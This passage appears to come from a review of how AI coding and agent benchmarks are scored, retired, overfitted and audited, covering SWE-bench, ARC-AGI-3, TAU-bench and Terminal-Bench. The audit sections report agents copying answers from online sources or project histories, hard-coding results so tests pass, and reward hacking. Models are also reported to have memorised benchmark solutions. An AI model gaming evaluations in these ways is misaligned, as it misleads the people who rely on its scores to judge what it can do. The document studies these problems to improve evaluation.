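| 5 seconds | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 second | 80 | 1 | 3 (3.16 before clipping) |

Between the two limits, each doubling in speed adds half a point. On a linear scale, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the expert's level, the one-second program would score 26 and could dominate the average over many tasks. The clip limits the effect of weak references. On SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of code speed-ups, one expert had improved a program by only 0.1%, and without the clip that task would have accounted for a third of the total score.

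The log-ratio score restored the three groups on ALE-Bench, while partial credit that stopped at the median human left all ten models tied. But graded scores don't always separate models better. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass/fail grading by medals split the top ten models into four groups, while the graded score split them into three. SWE-fficiency's official score is graded but couldn't separate any of seven models, because its averaging method lets failed tasks dominate. The proposal is most useful when many runs already beat the reference.

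This kind of scoring also needs a quantity to measure. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Dong and colleagues found 18 whose tests compare a quantity with a threshold. They reran 13 of these with four models. On one task, about optimising an investment portfolio, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's median speed-up was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two. They found no such quantity in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so this kind of scoring could not have kept that benchmark useful without new tasks.

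### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024, after screening 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and ruling out 68.3% of them. GPT-4o, in the best of several open-source harnesses, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The best reported score rose quickly at first, then more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

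That month OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because the benchmark had faulty tests and there was evidence that models had seen the answers in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. For example, a sympy task described one bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

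The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if none of them could be solved, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, or 438 tasks, so it must have solved at least 20 of the 82. Some may have been difficult rather than impossible, or the model may have memorised the answers. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Anthropic's release page mentioned signs of memorisation on some SWE-bench tasks.

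OpenAI first suspected memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2 attributed that parameter to a later version of the software in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5, which could see the solutions, question three models from different companies over 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one task from a short hint. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and repair from little more than its identification number.

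This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure in training therefore goes beyond the published examples. Liu and colleagues found no detectable relationship between a task's age and the top ten's success on it, although age is only a rough guide to exposure.

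### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and CAIS moved its public dashboard to it. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The company had found 200 broken tasks with the help of AI agents, while human engineers had found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

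If no agent could pass a broken task, scores couldn't have gone much above 70%. But some tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied repairs from the projects' histories. Faults that raise scores can partly offset those that lower them, so a plateau at 80% would not have meant that agents could do 80% of the work.

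No single benchmark has become the new standard. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports released with major models between 2024 and 2026, and found that only a third of the agent results could be compared with those of the same developer's previous flagship. The latest such report to include SWE-bench Verified is from April 2026. The scores below come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1*, which announced a coding model on 24 November 2026.

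| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 47.3 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| ProgramBench | 65.0 | 66.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE Marathon 1.2 | 73.1 | 68.8 | 58.1 |

All four benchmarks leave room for higher scores, but the three models already score close together on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode. Scores can also be close on a brand-new benchmark. On *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents look for bugs by using the software, the top five agents scored between 56.5% and 59.0% in the first published results. With 200 tasks, the standard error of one score is about 3.5 points. Developers had no time to tune to these tasks, so the scores must be close for other reasons, such as similar models and too few tasks.

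Even with partial credit and hidden tasks, a benchmark may not separate the top models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 expert-written tasks, 76 of which remain private, and gave partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which was not a significant difference. The third model was far behind at 46.5%.

### Prompt work or stronger models

None of these records shows a plateau caused by prompt work. To show one, a record would have to follow a single model through many prompts until the score stopped rising, with the harness (the tools and control code) unchanged. Public leaderboards list finished systems. On SWE-bench Verified, only 61 of the 134 entries name a single model in a usable form, and teams often changed the model and the harness at the same time.

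The entries that name their model show that work on harnesses raised many scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. One team entered the same model under the same harness name three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Differences that large are very unlikely to be luck, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much came from the prompt.

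Stronger models also raised scores without a new harness. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists SWE-agent as solving 22.4% of the tasks with GPT-4 and 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Liu and colleagues fitted separate effects for models and harnesses to 20 combinations, the estimated effects spanned 47.9 points across models and 37.6 across harnesses. They warn that these estimates are not causal, because teams choose models and harnesses together.

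The levelling-off near 80% had at least two other causes. One is that developers had stopped submitting their best systems to the official leaderboard. Its best entry in July 2026 was still at 79.2%, three months after Opus 4.7 had scored 87.6% in its developer's own test, and the entries that Liu and colleagues analysed all dated from 2025 or earlier. Scores that developers published themselves also paused, then rose with a new model. This suggests that the limits of earlier models were another cause, although the new model's harness may have changed too and memorised answers may have helped.

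The AssetOpsBench planning track comes closest to having the required record. But its short starter prompt seems to have reached the same top score as the longer prompts, so prompt work doesn't explain why scores stopped there.

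## Tests on hidden, new and different tasks

A leaderboard can show that a score rose, but not how much of the rise would remain on other tasks. To check this directly, evaluators can run the finished agent on tasks its developer never saw. If the score falls from 80% to 65%, one possible cause is tuning to the visible tasks, but the hidden tasks may also be harder. Running an untuned agent on both sets helps to distinguish these causes, because it faces the same change in difficulty but was not tuned to the visible tasks.

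Let V₀ and H₀ be the untuned agent's scores on the visible and hidden tasks, and V₁ and H₁ the tuned agent's. The amount by which the tuned agent falls further is

(V₁ − H₁) − (V₀ − H₀) = (V₁ − V₀) − (H₁ − H₀).

The right-hand side is the gain on the visible tasks minus the gain on the hidden ones, so the extra fall is the part of the gain that did not transfer. In the deep-research experiment by Lumer and colleagues, the optimised prompts scored 0.093 lower on the test tasks than on the validation tasks, but the starting prompts scored 0.030 higher on the test tasks, so the part that did not transfer was 0.123.

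This comparison assumes that a point means the same on both sets, which may be wrong if one is much harder. Suppose a better prompt doubles the odds of success on every task. It would raise an untuned agent's score from 50% to 67% on the easier set and from 10% to 18% on the harder one. The tuned agent's score would then fall about 8 points more than the untuned agent's between the two sets, although the improvement transferred perfectly. Chance also affects this extra fall, which has a standard error of about 6 points with 100 visible and 100 hidden tasks and two agents whose results differ on a fifth of them.

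The gap between public and hidden scores is sometimes clear. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) repeatedly pressed coding agents to raise a public score. That score reached 100%, while accuracy on hidden examples from the same data stayed near 81%.

### The public and private games of ARC-AGI-3

The hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, are deliberately different from the public ones. The tasks are small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set. There is a small risk that these games will leak, because they pass through the developers' servers.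 The foundation guards the other 55 more tightly and keeps them for its competition.

The score on a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. An agent that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the credit for using fewer actions than people is capped. An agent that finished every level with 29% more actions than the human baseline would score 60%, so a score of 60% does not mean that the agent solved 60% of the games.

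The foundation made the private games different because it thinks developers found a way to do well on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 by training on similar ones. The hidden puzzles closely resembled the public ones, so a developer could generate millions more like them, train a model on those and score well on the hidden set too. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched colours to the numbers that represent them in ARC files, although the prompt had not explained the mapping. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much that raised its score.

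The two sets differ by design, so a drop in score from public to private games is hard to interpret by itself. It isn't clear which set is harder. The paper, from April 2026, calls the private games significantly harder, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one in the same harness. But ARC Prize, in its current testing policy, calls the public games harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Because the organisers' descriptions conflict, an outsider who sees only a tuned agent's two scores can hardly correct for the difference in difficulty.

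### Two kinds of overfitting

The foundation wants to keep two kinds of overfitting off its official leaderboard. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and then tests it on those games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a "harness" that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or by writing strategies for such games into the harness. This agent may also do well on private games without being better at anything else, so hidden games can expose task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting.

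An experiment with hired researchers led the foundation to distrust special harnesses. The researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and the foundation then tested them on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. Results for the same model were extremely uneven. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On the game BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

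The foundation draws two conclusions from this. The first is that the format of the games does not hold the model back, which seems right, since the same model could read the grid and play TR87 almost perfectly once it had a suitable harness. The second is that a harness built for known games does not help on unknown ones, but the examples are weak evidence for this. TR87 was not among the three games that the researchers had targeted. If the variant was also new to them, the jump to 97.1% shows that the harness can help on an unknown game, although it did nothing on BP35. Two games can show that the effect varies, but showing that it depends on familiarity would require comparing average gains on seen and unseen games.

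The public competition provides better evidence. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June, to the company Tufa Labs. Tufa Labs' small open-source model played by writing and running Python, a method that ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. The company went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an open-weight model inside OpenAI's Codex harness. That agent tries short sequences of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can reread after its context has filled up.

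In March the best commercial model had scored 0.5% in a minimal harness. Some of the competition entries' lead comes from newer models, and one of Frieder's two selected submissions used weights from further training, so these scores do not measure the harnesses alone. Frieder credits many design and training choices together. But a winning score above 70% on private games is hard to reconcile with the view that special harnesses work only on games their builders have seen. The systems may still be overfitted to the domain, since the entrants designed them for this one kind of game.

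High scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Schema scored 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can study the 25 public games while designing a harness, even one whose method sounds as general as Schema's. The scoring method also raised the results, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

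### The dispute over a standard prompt

Under the official leaderboard's original rule, evaluators gave every model the same short system prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and asked for an action. They provided no tools or special harness, and they never reported public-set scores. The foundation wanted to treat a model like a person who walks into its testing centre without any briefing, and it argued that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for the task.

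Some program still has to show the model each grid and decide how much of the past it can see, even though the foundation called this testing without a harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects to how the official program handled the past. The program deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

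OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Together with the Schema result, this gives three scores for the same model on the same 25 games, though the reasoning setting varied somewhat.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official program | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
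| Schema | 95.35% |

The two settings also cut output tokens to about a sixth. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

This is a strong objection, because neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and uses both settings in its own products. Without these settings, the model is tested in conditions it rarely runs in, and a low score may reflect poor elicitation. The poem-writing experiments, in which one sentence about attainable scores changed the results, suggested that a shared prompt is not neutral either. But OpenAI tested its own model and reported results only for public games, so its experiment did not show that the gain would carry over to private ones.

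The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is doubtful because the two scores differ in model, harness and games. Opus 5's score almost certainly comes from the semi-private games, since it quadrupled the previous record, which was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on that set.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses are unacceptable if they were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that the developer did not create for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if the organisers report settings and costs clearly.

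ARC Prize lists results from special harnesses on a separate community leaderboard, where anyone can post a score. It reviews these entries lightly and does not verify them by default. The foundation values work on harnesses and expects the most general ideas to be built into models over time, as step-by-step reasoning, once a prompting technique, was built into OpenAI's o1.

Exceptional open-source entries can also earn a verified score if their public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. This check is useful for high scores, since an entry with 99% on the public games would need at least 84% on the semi-private ones. It means little for low scores, because an agent with 13% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would pass.

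### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September, ARC Prize began publishing results from two harnesses for some models. The Standard harness is the same for everyone and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for handling context, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at $18,817. Both scores are for the semi-private games, so knowledge of the public games cannot explain the 37-point gap. OpenAI's July experiment, which used an older model, had left that explanation open.

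The reasoning setting also affects scores more in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter. Lowering it from maximum to medium cut the Standard score from 62.7% to 38.6%, but the Provider Adapter still scored 98.4% at medium. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". One plausible explanation is that a model that loses its earlier thoughts needs a lot of reasoning to rebuild them on every turn. The cost figures fit this explanation, and so do the token counts, with the Provider Adapter runs using 49% fewer tokens on games solved in both harnesses.

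Constantin points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness. That is still a rise of 55 points, so the article's title is an overstatement. The new model and the Provider Adapter each made a large difference.

Scores have risen quickly since the release. The table combines the foundation's launch results, the results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the summer and September results above, and the December results that Faisal reports.

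| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC Prize's common harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
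| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

With Provider Adapters, the benchmark has become saturated within nine months, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart near the ceiling. They are 20.5 points apart in the common harness, which can therefore still rank models, but the ranking partly reflects how well each model performs without its usual memory. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each result, so small differences are weak evidence. The Provider Adapter column is more useful to buyers who want to know what a product can do, because it compares complete systems. The common harness is closer to a comparison of models, though its results depend on that harness.

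Results in both columns could reflect domain-specific overfitting in the models themselves. The format has been public since March, so a developer could have trained a later model on many similar games. Testing on private games in the same format would not reveal such training.

### New and private software tasks

Software benchmarks use new tasks mainly because the old ones may have been in the models' training data. SWE-rebench continually collects recent GitHub issues, so evaluators can choose tasks that appeared after a model's training ended. SWE-bench Pro has both public and private tasks. A lower score on new or private tasks needs to be interpreted as carefully as a lower score on a private game. New issues may come from harder projects, just as the new ImageNet pictures turned out to be harder than the old ones.

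This test also needs a comparison with a model that has no advantage on the old tasks. Suppose model A finished training before a set of issues appeared and model B finished afterwards. If B beats A by 15 points on these issues but only by 5 on still newer ones of similar difficulty, exposure is a likely reason for the larger lead. If B leads by the same amount on both sets, exposure probably added little. The harness has to stay the same throughout, because changing it could produce either result.

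Exposure to test questions does not always visibly raise scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence that exposure had inflated them. Their study covers models that answer questions, but agents working on public code repositories have more ways to find an existing solution.

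New tasks also need sound tests, which many of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro lacked. Once an evaluator publishes a new task, developers can tune to it, so its advantage is temporary.

### Whether a lead carries over to other benchmarks

To find domain-specific overfitting, one has to test an agent on a different kind of work. Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, compared agent rankings on six dissimilar benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rank correlations between these benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If these are Spearman correlations and the scores are roughly normal, an agent that outscores another on one benchmark has about a 61% chance of also outscoring it on a second when the correlation is 0.32, and about an 83% chance when it is 0.85.

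Bandel and colleagues conclude that current agents are optimised for particular kinds of task and do not generalise robustly. The correlations fit that view but could have other causes. An agent may be better at customer service than at coding simply because the work requires different skills. Noise also lowers correlations. If random error accounts for 30% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, even perfect agreement between the true abilities would produce a correlation of only about 0.7. The choice of agents matters too, because rankings change more between benchmarks when the agents are closely matched than when some are very weak.

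Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to take such instability into account. They propose ranking agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used for the ranking and their ranks on other tasks. They describe three tests, in order of increasing difference from the original tasks:

- **Held-out scenarios.** Split a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in both parts, and compare the rankings on the two parts.
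- **Held-out subsets.** Rank the agents on all subsets of a benchmark but one, test them on the remaining one, and repeat for each subset. For AssetOpsBench, this would show whether a ranking based on chillers and other equipment also holds for hydraulic pumps.
- **Reworded tasks.** Change the wording while keeping the task the same. "Chiller 6" might become "Unit-CHX-06", a period such as "last week" might appear in another form, or the question might include irrelevant details. An agent that really solves the task should do equally well on both versions.

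The reworded tasks are the most useful of these for detecting overfitted prompts, because rewording should barely change the difficulty. Running an untuned agent on both versions can confirm this. Testing on the held-out subsets resembles what happens when a company chooses an agent based on public results and then uses it on its own machines.

A correlation describes a whole set of agents, so it cannot by itself give one agent a place in a ranking. For that, Patel and colleagues suggest a score for each agent c:

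PV(c) = α·Ȳ − β·σ − γ·IQR.

Here Ȳ is the agent's average score on the original tasks, σ is the standard deviation of its rank across the three tests, and IQR is the interquartile range of its scores on individual scenarios, which is the spread of the middle half. The weights α, β and γ have not been chosen yet. The formula is meant to favor an agent with a slightly lower average if its results are more dependable.

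The formula has problems as it stands. With pass-or-fail scores, the interquartile range can only be 0 or 1. An agent that solves 74% of the scenarios would receive the full penalty, while one that solves 76%, or only 20%, would receive none. The standard deviation penalises an agent for moving up on new tasks as much as for moving down. Patel and colleagues also intend to choose the weights so that the new ranking best matches the results on held-out subsets and reworded tasks, so they would need another set of tasks to show that the ranking predicts anything.

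The proposal is not yet validated. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* is a position paper without new controlled experiments. Its main direct evidence is two correlations from the AssetOpsBench competition, and the one for execution was too uncertain to support much. Patel and colleagues do say what results would refute their position. For example, they expect the rank correlation to be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests, and the ten best agents by predictive validity to differ from the ten best by average score.

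These thresholds are easy to meet by chance. Replacing just one agent in the top ten satisfies the first condition. For the correlation, suppose agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and each half of a random split has 50 tasks. Noise of about 7 points in each score would then lower the expected correlation between the halves to about 0.67, even though both contain the same kind of task. Patel and colleagues call a failure on this first test "damning", but on a small benchmark it may mean only that there were too few tasks. The planned pilot study would be more convincing if it first measured how much rankings change between two random halves, then tested whether they change more on other equipment or with other wording.

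## Audits of runs, graders and reporting

An agent can outscore a rival, even on hidden tasks, without a better model or prompt. The grader may have skipped some of the rival's runs, the agent may have found the answers online, or its containers may have had more memory. Auditors can't detect these causes from the score alone, so they check the run records and the evaluation code.

### Runs that never reached the grader

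*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports such a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's benchmarks, an agent changes flight bookings for a customer played by a second language model. HAL ran nine models in both Tool-Calling, a harness specialised for this benchmark, and the Generalist, its own general-purpose harness. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. A reader could reasonably conclude that using a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

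The gap came from how conversations ended. TAU-bench grades a run only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often finished its work, sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the marker, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

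Liu graded the missing runs by replaying the agent's logged actions on a copy of the database and applying the benchmark's own rule, without calling any model. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, Tool-Calling's hardly changed, and the two tied overall.

Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. TAU-bench passes these if the database ends up unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. The corrected scores are fair for comparing the harnesses, but 43% probably overstates how many customers the agent helped. On tasks that require a change to the database, an agent that does nothing fails, and the Generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%.

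The tie is also an average over results that differ widely by model. After the correction, the Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, mostly by 3 points or less, and led by about 10 points with the other two. With 40 to 82 Generalist runs per model, chance could explain any of these gaps.

Liu's own audit also needed a correction. The first version, from September 2026, checked only the end of each record for traces of grading, so it missed 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored. HAL's maintainers reproduced the problem on their own archive in October, before Liu published the corrected figures.

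### Errors in costs, records and regrading

HAL also overstated the cost of many runs. Its software logged many model calls twice, once in a wrapper library and once in the program that contacts the model's provider, and then added up everything in the log. HAL listed 70 of 134 runs at exactly double their true cost and 46 at the correct cost. For example, it listed a run that cost $74.99 at $149.98.

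Whether a cost was doubled depended on the harness and the provider, so the error can distort cost comparisons. Liu did not check the web-browsing runs behind the ninefold cost difference described earlier. If only the higher figure was doubled, the true difference is under fivefold, and if only the lower one was, it is about 18-fold.

The run records also contained actions that the agent never took. TAU-bench's grader works out the correct final state of the database by replaying the reference solution through the same software that the agent used. That software adds the reference actions to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. Researchers who study these records, or train models on them, may mistake the grader's actions for the agent's.

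The last error concerns τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. Its command for regrading saved runs with newer grading code identifies one type of run by the agent's name. Four saved files used a slightly different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual actions but still reported a score.

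Even correct changes to a benchmark can affect its rankings. An announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, some up and some down. There was no warning that the old and new scores were not comparable.

Liu proposes several inexpensive checks:

- Report the share of runs that the grader scored. "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have alerted any reader to the problem with the Generalist.
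- Count each model call once, and publish the ratio between the logged total and this count.
- Label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- Name the version of the grading code, and publish the changes for each task after any regrading.
- Put corrections inside the downloadable dataset, where people who copy it will see them.

HAL's maintainers added notes to their web pages within five weeks of Liu's report, but by early November they had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived records. Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards because they use the same kinds of software. That is plausible, but an audit of two leaderboards cannot show how common such errors are.

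### What agents did during their runs

Kapoor and colleagues inspected 1,634 HAL run records with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search them for particular behaviour. They found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. Some agents also guessed from common patterns instead of searching. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

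Eight cases would hardly affect the averages. But the team manually checked only a sample of the records Docent had flagged, so it doesn't know how many cases the tool missed.

The records also showed why agents lost points. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. On AssistantBench, agents received conflicting instructions for when they could not find the information. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer, while the harness's were to return an answer and set a separate flag. Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which counted as a wrong answer. Removing this contradiction from the prompt could raise the score without making the agent better at research.

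Inspection also revealed that the few-shot harness in TAU-bench's official code included real benchmark tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, and withdrew the results. Liu's figures for the archived runs suggest that the leak did not help consistently. The few-shot harness scored higher than Tool-Calling with five models and lower with four. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the few-shot harness and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the leak.

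Agents look up answers far more often on some coding benchmarks. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, had an agent audit run records from SWE-bench Pro. The audit found that one leading model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor removed access to the project history and restricted the internet, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and its own model's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

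Runs in which the leading model retrieved the fix account for about 55 of its original 87 points, yet restricting internet access lowered its score by only 14. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without the fix, so the share of runs in which an agent copies an answer can greatly overstate how much copying raises its score. Even 14 points may be an overestimate, because restricting internet access can also block legitimate documentation.

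### Answers inside leaderboard entries

Sometimes the harness itself supplies the answer. Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to pass a task, from cheating, in which the people behind an entry alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks. It has described several cases in a statement on its leaderboard:

- One team had stored encrypted solutions in its agent's program.
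- Another team's set-up copied each task's tests into the agent's environment, which the team called an accident.
- One harness began its runs by writing a file of guidance for the model. On several occasions it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file.

Terminal-Bench removed the first two entries and scored the third's affected runs as zero. The third harness held three of the top six places in a copy of the version 2.0 leaderboard that Codesota made on 27 April 2026. Terminal-Bench's statement has no date or corrected totals, so it is unclear whether the scores in that copy already include the correction.

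A few leaked answers can change the order of the top entries. Each entry is scored on 445 runs, five for each of 89 tasks, so every run that changes from a pass to a fail lowers the score by 0.22 points. In April, the top six entries spanned 3.6 points, or 16 runs.

Terminal-Bench now requires a record of every passing run and has a language model check each one for reward hacking, though developers can contest the findings. NIST, the US standards agency, wants evaluators to agree on common methods and warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat.

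### Memory, time limits and failed machines

The computing resources available to an agent can change its score even if the model and harness stay fixed. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended processor or memory allowance, and the most generous had no upper limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

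Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended allowance mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents in the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were helping agents solve more tasks. On a statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of Python packages. With a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code, while a model that does the mathematics with Python's standard library can still succeed.

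The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic's engineers ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. They do not report a significance test. They have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured the effect.

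Time limits matter for the same reason, as LangChain found when its agent ran out of time at the highest reasoning setting. In 2025 Terminal-Bench asked a team that had changed the time limits to rerun its entry. According to Terminal-Bench (2025), the entry still ranked first with the correct limits.

A benchmark's own limits can also be too tight, as they were in eight of the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench repaired in May 2026. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs as a whole left the ranking of 19 agents much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. With that correlation, 12 of the 19 agents could still have moved two places each, for example. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench changes the first part of its version number when a change to tasks or resources requires developers to rerun their agents.

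Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks a score covers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. An agent that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23.

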